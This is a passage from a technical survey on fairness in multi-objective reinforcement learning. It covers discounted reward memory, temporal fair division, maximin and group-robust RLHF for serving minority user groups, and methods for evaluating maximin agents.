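In long runs, the totals themselves become a burden. With rewards of up to 1, a person's total can reach 10,000 after 10,000 steps. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Remember, but also, Forget*, propose to shrink the old total before adding each new reward:

new memory = γₚ × old memory + new reward,

where γₚ is between 0 and 1. With γₚ = 1 the agent remembers everything equally, and with γₚ = 0 it remembers only the current step.

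If no reward exceeds u, the memory never exceeds u/(1 − γₚ). The first reward is below this limit, and a memory at the limit stays there even after the largest possible reward, because

γₚ × u/(1 − γₚ) + u = u/(1 − γₚ).

For γₚ = 0.99 and u = 1, the limit is 100, however long the run lasts. Rounding to whole numbers leaves about 100 values per person instead of 10,000. With ten people, there are still around 10²⁰ combinations, so the memory is bounded but much too large for a table.

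Kumar and Yeoh prove a similar result for averages. An ordinary average never exceeds u, but updating it requires the number of steps so far, which grows without limit. Each new reward also affects the average less than the one before. The discounted version replaces the step count with a discounted count that never exceeds 1/(1 − γₚ), and the weight of the newest reward approaches 1 − γₚ.

The factor is easier to choose by its half-life, the number of steps after which a past reward counts half as much. The half-life is about 7 steps for γₚ = 0.9 and 69 for γₚ = 0.99. If vaccines are delivered monthly, a half-life of one year corresponds to a γₚ of about 0.944.

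Multiplying the memory by γₚ makes an old lead easier to make up, whereas the usual discounting of returns makes it harder. The discounted memory therefore reflects a different view of what people are owed, and is not just a way to find the same policy with less computation.

### How well forgetting worked

Kumar and Yeoh tested the idea on ten people who shared two items per step. Two of them always valued the items at 0.8 to 1, while the others' values varied between 0 and 1. The reward gave 10% weight to total utility and 90% to the change in the welfare of the memory, measured by the minimum or by Nash welfare. They trained every agent for a million steps with a standard policy-gradient algorithm, ten times per setting, on runs of 100 to 10,000 steps.

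The agent with perfect recall did well on runs of up to about 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps it was no fairer than the agent that remembered only the present. The agents with discounted memories stayed fair on long runs. A discount factor of γₚ = 0.9 was enough for Nash welfare, but the minimum needed 0.99. The paper measured every agent's fairness by the inequality of its undiscounted totals, so on long runs the agents with discounted memories were fairer even when all past rewards counted equally.

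That result depends on the task. The same two people have an advantage at every step, so an agent that balances each recent stretch also balances the whole run. A single large imbalance at the start would be a harder test.

Kumar and Yeoh call discounting a practical necessity, which is too strong. A million training steps contain only 100 runs of 10,000 steps, and they report in the appendix that the weaker agents sometimes seemed to be catching up when training ended. Under a minimum, an agent with perfect recall needs to know only how far each person's total is above the lowest, and these gaps stay small as long as the policy is fair. Kumar and Yeoh gave their agent the full totals instead. The agent without memory is also a weak comparison under the minimum, because only two of ten people receive anything at each step, so the lowest current utility is always zero and this agent gets no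 reward for fairness.

### The price of forgetting

Suppose Alice receives 1 at each of ten steps before Bob arrives, and from then on the agent gives each item to whoever has the lower memory. With perfect recall, Bob receives the next ten items. With γₚ = 0.9, he receives the next five and then they take turns, so Alice keeps about half of her lead.

Kumar and Yeoh consider this an advantage, because Alice took nothing from Bob while he was absent. But the numbers would be the same if Bob had been there all along and the agent had wrongly refused him. Discounting has the same effect in both cases, because the memory records only how much each person received, not why. If late arrival is the concern, the designer could count rewards only from when Bob joins, without discounting them.

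Discounting past rewards also gives an agent a reason to delay. With γₚ = 0.9, a past reward keeps only about 12% of its weight after 20 steps, so an agent that cannot serve someone for a while will later have little reason to make up for it. The paper supports discounting with psychological research in which people forgive more readily as time passes. This research shows how people tend to judge the past, but it doesn't show that a victim's claim has shrunk or supply a value for γₚ. The paper itself considers perfect recall especially relevant to long-term healthcare and education funding.

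### Not knowing when the run will end

The difficulty of being fair at every moment predates these learning methods. *Long-term Fairness with Bounded Worst-case Losses* (Balan, Richards and Luke, 2008), a technical report from George Mason University, studies an agent that repeatedly chooses from the same actions with fixed rewards. Each person's utility is the average of their past rewards, and the agent compares lists of utilities by leximin. In the opening example, two professors take turns teaching the harder of two classes.

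If the run never ends, only the proportions of the actions matter, and a series of linear programmes finds the best proportions. A repeating sequence of actions can achieve these if all rewards are rational numbers, but may not be able to otherwise. For example, if the easy class is worth 1 to one professor and √2 to the other, and the hard class is worth nothing to either, the best proportions are irrational, so no repeating sequence can match them exactly.

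Finite runs are harder. One of their examples resembles the three-action problem, with rewards of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (1, 1).

| Length of the run | Best actions, in any order | Lowest total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| 2 | (10, 0), (0, 10) | 10 |
| 3 | (10, 0), (0, 10), (1, 1) | 11 |
| 4 | (10, 0) twice, (0, 10) twice | 20 |

No sequence is best both after one round and after two. Starting with (1, 1) limits the lowest total after two rounds to 2, while starting with either of the other choices leaves someone with nothing after one round. An agent that knows how likely the run is to end after each round can weigh these outcomes against each other. If the run must end after one or two rounds, starting with (1, 1) gives the higher expected minimum average only when the chance of ending after the first is above 80%.

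When the odds are unknown, Balan and colleagues suggest limiting how far anyone falls behind the best long-run average, which here is 5 per round. Alternating between the first two actions never leaves anyone more than 5 behind. Taking each action twice in a row leaves someone up to 10 behind. Choosing between them by fair coin toss leaves the worse-off person about 40 behind on average after 100 rounds.

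Choosing whatever looks fairest after the next step is worse still. An agent that does this always takes (1, 1), because leaving both people 4 behind seems better than leaving one person 5 behind. After 100 rounds, both people are 400 behind.

Finding the sequence with the smallest possible worst shortfall is NP-hard, but a simple rule keeps the shortfall bounded. The agent ignores actions whose best proportion is zero and, from the rest, takes the one with the lowest ratio of times used to best proportion. In the example, the agent alternates between actions and never leaves anyone more than 5 behind, so the average shortfall per round approaches zero. The guarantee assumes that actions never affect later options or rewards, so it doesn't directly apply to a doughnut shop where customers may be absent.

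If the items change from round to round, dividing them fairly in an early round can prevent a fair division later. Suppose two people agree on the value of every item. Two items worth 1 each arrive in the first round, and one item worth 2 arrives in the second. Both people can have a total of at least 1 after the first round only if each gets one item, but the final totals are then 3 and 1. Giving both of the first items to one person and the later item to the other would give each a final total of 2.

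Research on such problems, called *temporal fair division*, has found many similar conflicts. A common requirement is that after every round, nobody would prefer another person's share to their own once a single item is removed from it. *Temporal Fair Division of Indivisible Items* (2024) cites a case with three people and 23 items that shows the limits of this requirement. A person's maximin share is the most they could guarantee themselves by dividing the items into n bundles, where n is the number of people, and receiving the worst one. According to *Temporal Fair Division of Indivisible Mixed Manna* (2026), any allocation of desirable items that meets the requirement gives each person at least 1/n of their maximin share after every round. The bound is exact in the example above, where the second person ends with 1 out of a maximin share of 2.

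The problem remains hard when the goal is to minimize total envy rather than meet a strict guarantee. *Minimizing Cumulative Envy in Allocating a Sequence of Items* (2026) proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can come within a constant factor of the optimum unless P = NP, even if everyone values the items identically. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) reports a finding by Choi and Li that strict fairness over time remains impossible in most settings even if items can be held back for later rounds.

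Checking fairness less frequently is often more practical. Klassen and colleagues recommend periodic checks for a robot that takes some time to complete each round of deliveries, because a check halfway through a round would make the robot seem to be ignoring the people it has not yet reached.

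## Training a language model for its worst-served group of users

The restaurant-booking assistant in the previous section served five friends and knew what each of them liked. A public chatbot serves millions of people, and its developers have to infer what they want from samples of their choices. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. Developers train a language model on examples of good answers. The result is the reference model.
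2. People compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, and the developers fit a reward model that predicts which reply people prefer.
3. The developers train the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

The reward model usually follows the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that someone prefers reply A to reply B is

1/(1 + e^(−(reward of A − reward of B))).

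Suppose 90% of people always prefer a short answer, A, and 10% always prefer a detailed one, B. A single reward model fitted to everyone has to predict that A wins 90% of comparisons, so it sets A's reward ln 9, or about 2.2, above B's. If the reference model gives both answers equally often, the trained model's odds of giving A are 9^(1/β) to 1, where β is the strength of the penalty. It gives A 90% of the time with β = 1 and almost 99% of the time with β = 0.5, and with β = 0.1 the odds are about 3.5 billion to 1. The model can therefore give the majority's preferred answer almost every time. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that this kind of unfairness comes from the averaged objective, so corrections after deployment leave the cause in place.

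If each group values its preferred answer at 1 and the other at 0, the maximin policy gives A and B equally often, and each group's expected value is 0.5. If both groups value a third answer, perhaps a short summary followed by details, at 0.7, the maximin policy always gives that answer.

### MaxMin-RLHF

The starting point for maximin training of language models is the work of Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They first prove a limit on what a single reward model can do. For a group that makes up a share η of the population, the distance between the parameters of the shared reward model and those of the group's own is at least

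ε(1 − η)/(4D).

Here ε measures how much the group's choices differ from other people's, and D is an upper limit on the size of the numbers that represent a reply. With two groups, ε is the same for both, so in a 90–10 split the minority's bound is nine times the majority's.

A second theorem gives a similar bound on how much worse a group fares than it would with a language model trained for it alone. Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result for RLHF with a single reward. But when groups want opposite answers, a maximin model can't serve every group as well as separate models would either. The theorem explains why small and distinctive groups lose most from averaging, but the case for maximin needs a separate argument about fairness.

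Their method doesn't need to know who belongs to which group:

1. Choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. Assign each person to the reward model that best predicts all of that person's choices.
3. Refit each reward model to the people assigned to it, and repeat from step 2 until the groups settle.
4. Estimate each group's expected reward under the current language model.
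5. Update the language model to raise the lowest of these, with the usual penalty, and repeat from step 4.

Steps 4 and 5 resemble the policy-gradient method of Ju and colleagues. The training objective averages each group's reward over prompts and replies before taking the minimum across groups, so it is an SER objective. A group can have a good average reward and still get poor answers on some subjects.

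In a first experiment with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were too long, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short. A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 simulated the users. The table shows the single reward model's accuracy for two groups with different tastes, and how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's replies to the original model's.

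| Training | Reward accuracy, group A | Reward accuracy, group B | Win rate, group A | Win rate, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, groups 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward, groups 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Single reward, groups 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| Single reward, groups 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

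With a 10:1 split, the single reward model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than random guessing. But the last row seems to come from training on equal groups, so it is fairer to compare it with the first row than with the 10:1 row. By that comparison, MaxMin-RLHF raised group B's win rate by 8 percentage points here and by 2 to 3 points in two other pairs of groups. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points.

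These results come from GPT-2 (2019) and Tulu2-7B (2023), both far weaker than today's leading systems. Later experiments have mostly used models with 3 billion parameters or fewer, so it is unclear how maximin training would work at the largest scale. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes some of the links between such methods and social choice theory as "preprint-level rather than settled practice".

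### Naming the group in the prompt

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, do without a separate reward model. They build on direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model itself to make preferred replies more likely and rejected ones less likely. Their version minimises the loss of the group for which the model predicts preferences worst. As in the game with an opponent who chooses the weights, each group has a weight, which grows with the losses the group has accumulated. (The method's abbreviation, GRPO, more often stands for group relative policy optimisation, where a "group" is a batch of replies to one prompt.)

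The larger difference from MaxMin-RLHF is that the prompt includes the user's group. The model can then give one group the short answer and the other the detailed answer, so it no longer has to trade off their preferences in a shared reply. The only remaining trade-off between the groups comes from the model's limited capacity and training.

Ramesh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. The preferred reply was the country's most popular answer, and the rejected one was another answer chosen at random. Over five training runs, the group-robust method had lower worst-group loss and higher worst-group accuracy than the same method without group weights. It gave more weight to the two countries that started with the lowest accuracy. In simulations, it also did better than weighting groups by size alone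 when the groups had different patterns of preference. Ramesh and colleagues concede that the method has no significant advantage when groups are balanced and equally hard to learn.

### When the minority is very small

MaxMin-RLHF fits each group's reward model only to that group's data, so the model for a small minority is unreliable. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film-review experiment with smaller minorities and found that MaxMin-RLHF brings the minority close to parity only when its share is at least roughly 20%. Their method also maximises the lowest group reward, but its reward models share a layer that learns from every group's choices, and only a small part of each model is specific to one group.

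The table gives the minority's average score in two tasks, writing reviews with GPT-2 and solving school mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The last row gives the scores from maximin training with the true rewards.

| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, shared | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
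| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| True rewards | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

Sharing helped at every level in the review task, where both groups wanted short text, so there was a common preference to learn. In mathematics it helped only up to a 10% share. MaxMin-RLHF also scored higher in mathematics with a 1% minority than with a 5% one, which suggests that chance differences between training runs are large.

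*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) compares training on the groups' average reward, training on the minimum, and a method that adapts each group's weight. The adaptive method keeps a running average of each group's rewards during training and gives more weight to groups with lower averages. A group with an average of 0.6 gets about 7.4 times the weight of a group with an average of 0.8.

The experiments tested three small models on two opinion surveys, one international and one American. The adaptive method raised the lowest group's score by up to 28% over average training and usually had a higher overall average than minimum training. Minimum training sometimes did better. When Llama-3.2-3B ranked answers to the American survey, minimum training had a better lowest score than the adaptive method (0.294 against 0.285) but a lower average (0.434 against 0.499). For the smallest model,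 minimum training had the higher average in one task (0.823 against 0.780).

Srewa and colleagues combine the groups' scores for each reply before averaging over replies, so training on the minimum optimises the ESR criterion. But they evaluate the models by the lowest group average, which is the SER criterion. This mismatch may partly explain why minimum training did worse.

### Taking the minimum while the model writes

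A designer can also leave the model unchanged and apply maximin while it generates text. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) does this for objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness instead of groups of users. In the main tests, the model proposes 16 continuations, each 16 tokens (words or parts of words) long. For each continuation, separate networks predict how well the finished reply would score on each objective. The method finds the weights that make the best weighted score as low as possible, picks the continuation with the highest score under those weights, and repeats. The predictions account for the text so far, so an objective that the first half of a reply neglects can get more weight in the second half.

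In theory, the method should draw a continuation at random, with better continuations more likely to be chosen. The practical version always takes the highest-scoring candidate, so it may make the same lopsided choices as the greedy agent in the three-action problem.

Son and colleagues used GPT-4o to score replies and compared each reply's lowest score with that of the original model's reply. Their method won 59.1% of the time, and the same procedure with equal weights won 57.6%. The 1.5-point difference could be due to chance with about 1,000 prompts, although the gains were larger when measured with their reward models. Their method took 3.28 seconds to generate 100 tokens, compared with 3.14 for equal weights and 0.32 for ordinary generation. A model trained to imitate the method's replies won 57.9% of the time and generated text at the ordinary speed.

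If the system knows who the user is, it may not need to give everyone the same answer. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, learn a policy that can answer groups differently, even when a person belongs to several groups at once. They aim to ensure that, within every group, no fixed mixture of replies would be much preferred to the policy's replies. They measure each group's loss by its distortion, which is the highest average utility any fixed mixture could give the group, divided by the average utility the policy gives it.

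In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that ignores groups, so the group got roughly 93% of its benchmark instead of 78%. The test involved choosing among fixed options, so it provides little evidence about training a model to write. The error bound depends on the number of comparisons from each group, so a group with 1% of the users requires about ten times as many comparisons across all users as one with 10%.

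### From single replies to long conversations

When a model writes one reply and receives one score, each run contains a single decision. No reward has accrued when the model chooses its reply, so it has no past rewards to remember under either SER or ESR. This also holds when the model generates the reply token by token, because the reward comes only at the end and the state includes the text so far.

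Randomising still matters under SER because it lets the model balance two groups by varying its answers. The model can't do this if the operator makes it always choose the most likely next token, since it then gives the same answer to the same prompt every time. Under ESR, the model needs a single reply that suits both groups.

Memory becomes useful again when one conversation contains several scored decisions. Suppose two colleagues share an assistant and disagree about ten requests in a row. Under ESR, the assistant should know how well it has served each of them so far. The transcript contains its past replies but may not show how satisfied each colleague was, and the system may drop older text from a long conversation. Under SER, the assistant may need a record of how well it has served each colleague only if it can't randomise and people's requests or reactions are unpredictable.

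No published experiment seems to train a language model on the minimum over a whole conversation and give it a record of each person's past rewards. The method of Srewa and colleagues keeps a record of rewards during training, but the finished model doesn't use it. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) tests existing models with several users. It argues that an agent needs an explicit rule for settling conflicts and that training for a single user provides none, so models may favour whoever writes most assertively. A developer could try adding each person's reward so far to the prompt and rewarding the model for each rise in the minimum, but nobody knows how well this would work.

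### Objections to training for the worst-served group

MaxMin-RLHF can sort people into groups by their choices, but the developer must set the number of groups. If a 10% minority contains two halves that want opposite things, one reward model for the whole minority averages their preferences, and the original problem recurs within the minority. Smaller groups reduce this problem but leave less data for each. Demographic labels are an imperfect substitute, since Son and colleagues cite evidence that such labels don't necessarily predict what an individual wants.

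A group whose members disagree can also end up with most of the weight in training. If its members split evenly on every pair of replies, the lowest possible loss in direct preference optimisation is ln 2, or 0.69, compared with 0.33 for a group that splits 90–10. A method that minimises the largest loss will keep increasing the evenly split group's weight even after that group's loss has reached its minimum. Ramesh and colleagues largely avoided this by using each country's most popular answer as the preferred reply.

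People may also exaggerate their dissatisfaction if the model favours whoever seems worst served. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that give people no reason to misreport their preferences, such as following one person chosen at random.

The most serious objection is that adding a constant to all of one group's rewards can change the maximin policy, as in the reservoir example. The constant doesn't affect the group's predicted choices, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between rewards. Suppose the first group prefers A in 90% of comparisons and the second prefers B in 55%. The reward gaps are then 2.20 and 0.20. The table shows the maximin policy for three choices of zero point, ignoring the penalty for leaving the reference model.

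| Zero point | First group's rewards for A and B | Second group's rewards for A and B | Maximin policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group's less preferred reply | 2.20, 0 | 0, 0.20 | B 92% of the time |
| Each group's average over the two replies | 1.10, −1.10 | −0.10, 0.10 | A and B equally often |
| As in the first row, but with 5 added for the second group | 2.20, 0 | 5, 5.20 | Always A |

All three rows fit the same comparisons equally well, so more data wouldn't help a developer choose between them. In the first row, a group that hardly cares which reply it gets determines nearly all the replies.

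Mukherjee and colleagues state a lemma that seems to avoid the problem but does not hold in general. According to the lemma, the group with the lowest reward is the one whose ideal distribution of replies is the most random. But adding a constant to one group's rewards can change which group has the lowest reward without changing any group's ideal distribution.

An average of the groups' rewards, like any weighted sum, avoids the problem of the zero point, but the size of the reward gaps still matters. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) cites Harsanyi's theorem to justify aiming for the average. A developer who prefers maximin could measure each group's gain over the reference model, or compare each group's result with the best it could achieve, as Brodkey and colleagues do. The first option preserves any advantage the reference model already gives the majority. The second requires a meaningful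 zero for each group's utility, which can't be determined from comparisons between replies.

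## Checking a maximin agent and running it after training

The evaluator has to check the trained agent against the objectives, scales and criterion the designer chose. Scores from training are a poor guide, because they reflect exploratory actions and may measure something other than what the designer wanted. The evaluator should freeze the policy, switch off exploration (but not any randomising that belongs to the policy) and collect fresh runs.

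### First test: report both scores and every return

The evaluator should report the minimum of the average returns (SER), the average of each run's minimum return (ESR), and the average return on every objective. If SER and ESR are close and both low, the same objective probably does worst in nearly every run, and the average returns show which one. A large gap means that different objectives do worst in different runs. This is acceptable under SER, but if the agent is meant for ESR, it suggests that the agent was trained for the wrong criterion, unless the environment makes the gap unavoidable.

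Separate returns also help explain a bad decision. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that breaks a vase. With a single value per action, its designers learn only that swerving would have scored about 3.45 lower. With separate values, they might learn that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. They can then tell whether the robot overestimated the risk to the dog or gave that risk too much weight.

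Each trained agent needs its own scores. Suppose a designer trains two agents on the three-action problem with γ = 0.9, and one always takes a1 while the other always takes a2. Each agent has a minimum return of 0, but their returns average (15, 15), which looks like a perfect result.

Estimating a minimum from a sample also introduces a bias. Suppose two independent objectives each return 1 or −1 with equal chance. Both averages are 0, so the SER score is 0. But at least one objective returns −1 in three runs out of four, so the average minimum of single runs is

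¾ × (−1) + ¼ × 1 = −0.5.

This is the correct ESR score but a bad estimate of SER. Averaging each objective over a batch of n runs and then taking the lowest average reduces the error but doesn't remove it. The expected result is −C(2n, n)/4ⁿ.

| Runs in the batch | Expected lowest average |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.500 |
| 10 | −0.176 |
| 100 | −0.056 |
| 1,000 | −0.018 |

The bias grows with the number of objectives. With five objectives of this kind, the minimum within a single run averages −0.94, although each objective's average is still 0.

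To estimate SER, the evaluator should therefore pool all the runs before taking the minimum, and use the same number of runs for every agent being compared, because an agent with fewer runs tends to look worse. To see how much bias may remain, the evaluator can make a second estimate, using half of the runs to find the objective with the lowest return and the other half to estimate that objective's return. This second estimate is, if anything, too high on average, because the chosen objective may not truly be the lowest. The true score lies between the expected values of the two estimates.

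Variation between runs can matter even when the designer wants to maximise SER. *The impact of environmental stochasticity on value-based multiobjective reinforcement learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2021) proposes maximising SER subject to a limit on this variation. Their example is a fishing company that cares about its average catch, but has storage problems after large catches and unhappy customers after small ones.

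### Second test: hide the accrued reward

Next, the evaluator replaces the policy's record of accrued rewards with a fixed value and measures how much the score falls. In the luck problem, where the first reward is (4, 0) or (0, 4) at random, the ESR score of a working agent falls from 4 to 2. If the score doesn't change in a task like this, the agent has not learned to use its record.

A fall in the score shows that this agent relies on the record, but another agent might do as well without one. To find out, the designer has to train a second agent that never sees the record.

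Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley made this comparison in Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test in which a submarine trades travel time against the value of the treasure it reaches. They used a threshold instead of a minimum, asking the agent to fetch the most valuable treasure it could within 16 steps. That treasure is worth 50 and takes 14 steps to reach. Over 20 training runs of each version, the agent that took its accrued reward into account learned to fetch it, while the agent that did not did very poorly on treasure.

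The second agent's mistake begins near the end of the route. After 13 steps it is directly above the treasure worth 50, and another worth 124 is six steps away. The agent carries on because six is below the limit of 16, ignoring the 13 steps it has already used. It then learns that this route takes too long and settles for a treasure close to the start.

Nothing in this task is random, so a fixed route to the right treasure needs no memory. The learning method needs the record of past rewards because it adds them to predicted ones when it compares actions. Vamplew and Foale make the same point about value-based methods, which choose actions by predicting their returns. The test can therefore show a loss even where a memoryless policy would be good enough.

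### Third test: change the start and the early luck

A policy can balance the objectives on average over all starting states but still favor one objective from each state, as in the example from Cousins and colleagues in which one of two people gets an early bonus. The evaluator should therefore report the scores for each starting state separately and test some states that were rare in training. If scores drop sharply from a rare starting state, the agent may have learned a fixed routine.

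The evaluator should also set the early rewards by hand and watch what the agent does next. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley trained agents on a problem whose first reward is (1, 0) or (3, 0), with equal chance. The agent then chooses among five actions that trade one objective against the other, and it needs a total of at least 4.4 on the first objective. The agent trained for ESR took the action with the highest reward on the first objective after (1, 0), and the one with the highest reward on the second after (3, 0). A deterministic agent trained for SER took the same middle action in both cases. If an ESR agent does the same, it is either ignoring its past rewards or optimizing the wrong criterion.

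Luck during training can change the policy. In one of the 20 SER training runs, the first reward averaged 1.891 instead of 2 over 1,000 episodes, and the agent learned a different action from the rest. Luck also affected the evaluation. The middle action gives an average of 4.5 on the first objective, but in two of the training runs the average over 200 test episodes fell below 4.4. This is about as many as expected, because the standard error is 1/√200, or 0.07, so roughly one correct agent in 13 would seem to fail. A designer should train several agents and use more test episodes when the margin is small.

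### Tied actions and misleading value estimates

These tests can reveal a fault in value-based learning. *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) calls it value function interference. The agent stores an average return vector for each action, and the utility of that average can differ from the utility of any return the agent actually gets.

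In one example, the utility is twice the first objective minus the product of the other two. One action gives (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) at random, and both outcomes have a utility of 9. Their average, (7, −3, −3), has a utility of only 5. A second action always gives (8, −3, −3), with a utility of 7. The agent compares the utilities of the average rewards, so it prefers the second action, although the first is better in every run. The experiments covered many combinations of learning rate and exploration, with 100 trials of each. Of all the trials with a learning rate of 0.7 or less, all but one ended with the wrong action.

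The same thing can happen in a deterministic environment. Suppose the first action instead leads to a state where the agent can choose either of those two outcomes. Because they tie, an agent that breaks ties at random keeps switching between them, and its estimate for the earlier step again drifts towards the average. Always choosing the first-listed action in a tie reduced the number of wrong final policies by 1,493, or almost 30% of all trials. Always choosing the last-listed action reduced it by 1,385, so most of the improvement came from removing the randomness rather than from favouring the right answer.

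Some trials still failed, apparently because the action the agent rated best kept changing during learning. When Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues lowered one of the tied rewards by just 0.0001, the agent found the best policy in nearly all trials.

Under a minimum, interference makes options look better than they are. Suppose going left leads to a choice between (4, 1) and (1, 4), while going right gives (2, 2). If the agent switches between the tied actions, its estimate for going left approaches (2.5, 2.5), which beats (2, 2), even though every run to the left has a minimum of 1. Going left is therefore a mistake under ESR, and it is correct under SER only if the trained agent keeps mixing the two actions. Fixed tie-breaking thus suits ESR but can prevent an SER agent from following its best policy. An evaluator can detect the error by comparing the agent's predicted return with its measured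 return.

Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues also studied overestimation, a common error in value-based learning. They added the same positive error to the estimated values of ten policies. This never changed which policy a weighted sum selected, but even a small error often changed which one a threshold rule selected. Chebyshev distance was affected more than the weighted sum but less than the threshold rule. It penalises the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point, so it is similar to maximising the minimum of weighted objectives. Without the weights, a uniform error would raise every policy's minimum equally and leave the choice unchanged. Plain maximin can still select the wrong policy when the errors differ between objectives or between actions.

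### When a good choice depends on other runs

Value-based learning has a more serious problem under SER when transitions are random. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley show this with Space Traders, in which a ship delivers goods to another planet and returns with the payment. On each leg it can fly directly, which fails 10% of the time, teleport, which takes no time but fails 15% of the time, or take a slower safe route. The goal is the shortest average time with at least an 88% chance of completing both legs.

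Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025), in *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*, repeated the experiment with 20 training runs. The table shows how many runs ended with each policy, first with a constant learning rate and then with one that shrank to zero. The counts come from their 2024 preprint of the same title.

| Outward, then return | Chance of success | Average time | Constant rate | Shrinking rate |
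|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, safe | 90% | 14.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Safe, direct | 90% | 19.9 | 13 | 20 |
| Safe, safe | 100% | 22.0 | 4 | 0 |
| Safe, teleport | 85% | 12.0 | 2 | 0 |

The best of the nine deterministic policies is in the first row. The agent misses it because, once it has reached the other planet, it considers only the present run and ignores the runs that would already have failed on the way out. Those failures are the reason to return safely after a direct flight out. Flying back directly succeeds 90% of the time, which seems good enough, so the agent always does so and therefore has to take the safe route out. The shrinking learning rate made the agent reach the wrong result more consistently.

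Ding and colleagues tried three remedies, all with the shrinking learning rate:

- Giving a reward of −1 for a failed trip led to the best policy in all 20 runs, but the remedy stopped working when they added one more state to the outward flight.
- Estimating what happens in the runs that never reach the current state also worked every time, until they swapped the travel times of the two legs.
- Choosing a complete policy at the start of each run succeeded in all but one trial across every version of the task. But with three actions per state, ten states already give 59,049 policies to compare.

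These experiments used a threshold, but the problem can also arise under a minimum. Suppose half of all runs end immediately with (4, 0), and in the other half the agent chooses between (2, 2) and (0, 4). Always taking (0, 4) gives an average of (2, 2) and an SER score of 2, while always taking (2, 2) gives an average of (3, 1) and a score of 1. A learner that considers only the current run compares minimums of 2 and 0 and takes (2, 2), which is right under ESR but not under SER. The accrued reward does not help here, because it is zero whenever the agent has a choice.

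Small estimation errors should do less harm under a minimum than under a threshold. If every estimate is within ε of its true value, choosing the wrong action loses at most 2ε in the minimum value, whereas an error that moves an action across a threshold can cause a large loss.

Ding and colleagues recommend studying policy-gradient methods, which evaluate a whole policy instead of one choice at a time. This seems right for SER maximin, and the method of Ju and colleagues already works this way. Randomising can also help. In Space Traders, a policy that teleports out and returns safely in 65% of runs, and takes the safe route both ways in the rest, succeeds 90.25% of the time with an average time of 13.2. It succeeds more often and takes less time than the best deterministic policy.

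### Rewards after deployment

An agent that passes every test may still fail in use if it stops receiving rewards. Vamplew and Foale point out that an agent whose policy depends on accrued rewards must keep receiving rewards after training, even if it no longer learns.

Getting the rewards after training is easy in a video game or in online trading, where the same signal is still available. It is harder for a robot that folds clothes or handles liquids, because measuring the reward may require thermal cameras, motion-capture equipment or accelerometers that exist only in the laboratory. A simulator may also calculate rewards from internal quantities that no real-world sensor can measure. Sensors that are available after training can also break.

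Vamplew and Foale suggest using a reward model in place of the true reward. The model predicts the vector reward from the state, the action and the next state. The designer can train it on recorded steps with their true rewards, which should be easier than inferring rewards from people's preferences, as developers of language models do.

Their second example shows the risk under ESR. It extends the luck problem with a safe route that gives a total of (3, 3) in every run. An agent that sees the true rewards takes the lucky route, makes the second choice that balances the first reward, and scores 4. If the agent uses the reward model instead, its record always shows the average first reward, (2, 2), so it makes the wrong second choice half of the time.

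| Record during training | Record after training | Route | ESR score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | True rewards | Lucky | 4 |
| True rewards | Reward model | Lucky | 2 |
| Reward model | Reward model | Safe | 3 |

The trained agent has also never seen a record of (2, 2) at that point, so it may behave unpredictably there. An evaluator can find this problem before deployment by repeating the second test with the model's predictions instead of a fixed value.

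If a designer knows that rewards will be unavailable later, Vamplew and Foale advise training the agent on the model's rewards instead of the true ones. This works in their example but can fail in others. Suppose the second step of the lucky route always gives (2, 2). The model then predicts a total of (4, 4), so an agent trained on its predictions prefers this route to the safe one. The true total is (6, 2) or (2, 6), with a minimum of 2. It would be better to show the policy only the predicted rewards but score each training run by the true ones. The agent would then learn to take the safe route and score 3.

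Vamplew and Foale also suggest borrowing methods for agents that have more information in training than in use. One kind trains a fully informed agent and then derives a less informed one from it. Another uses the full information only in the value estimates that guide training. The second looks safer here, since an agent that copied the fully informed one would take the lucky route and score 2.

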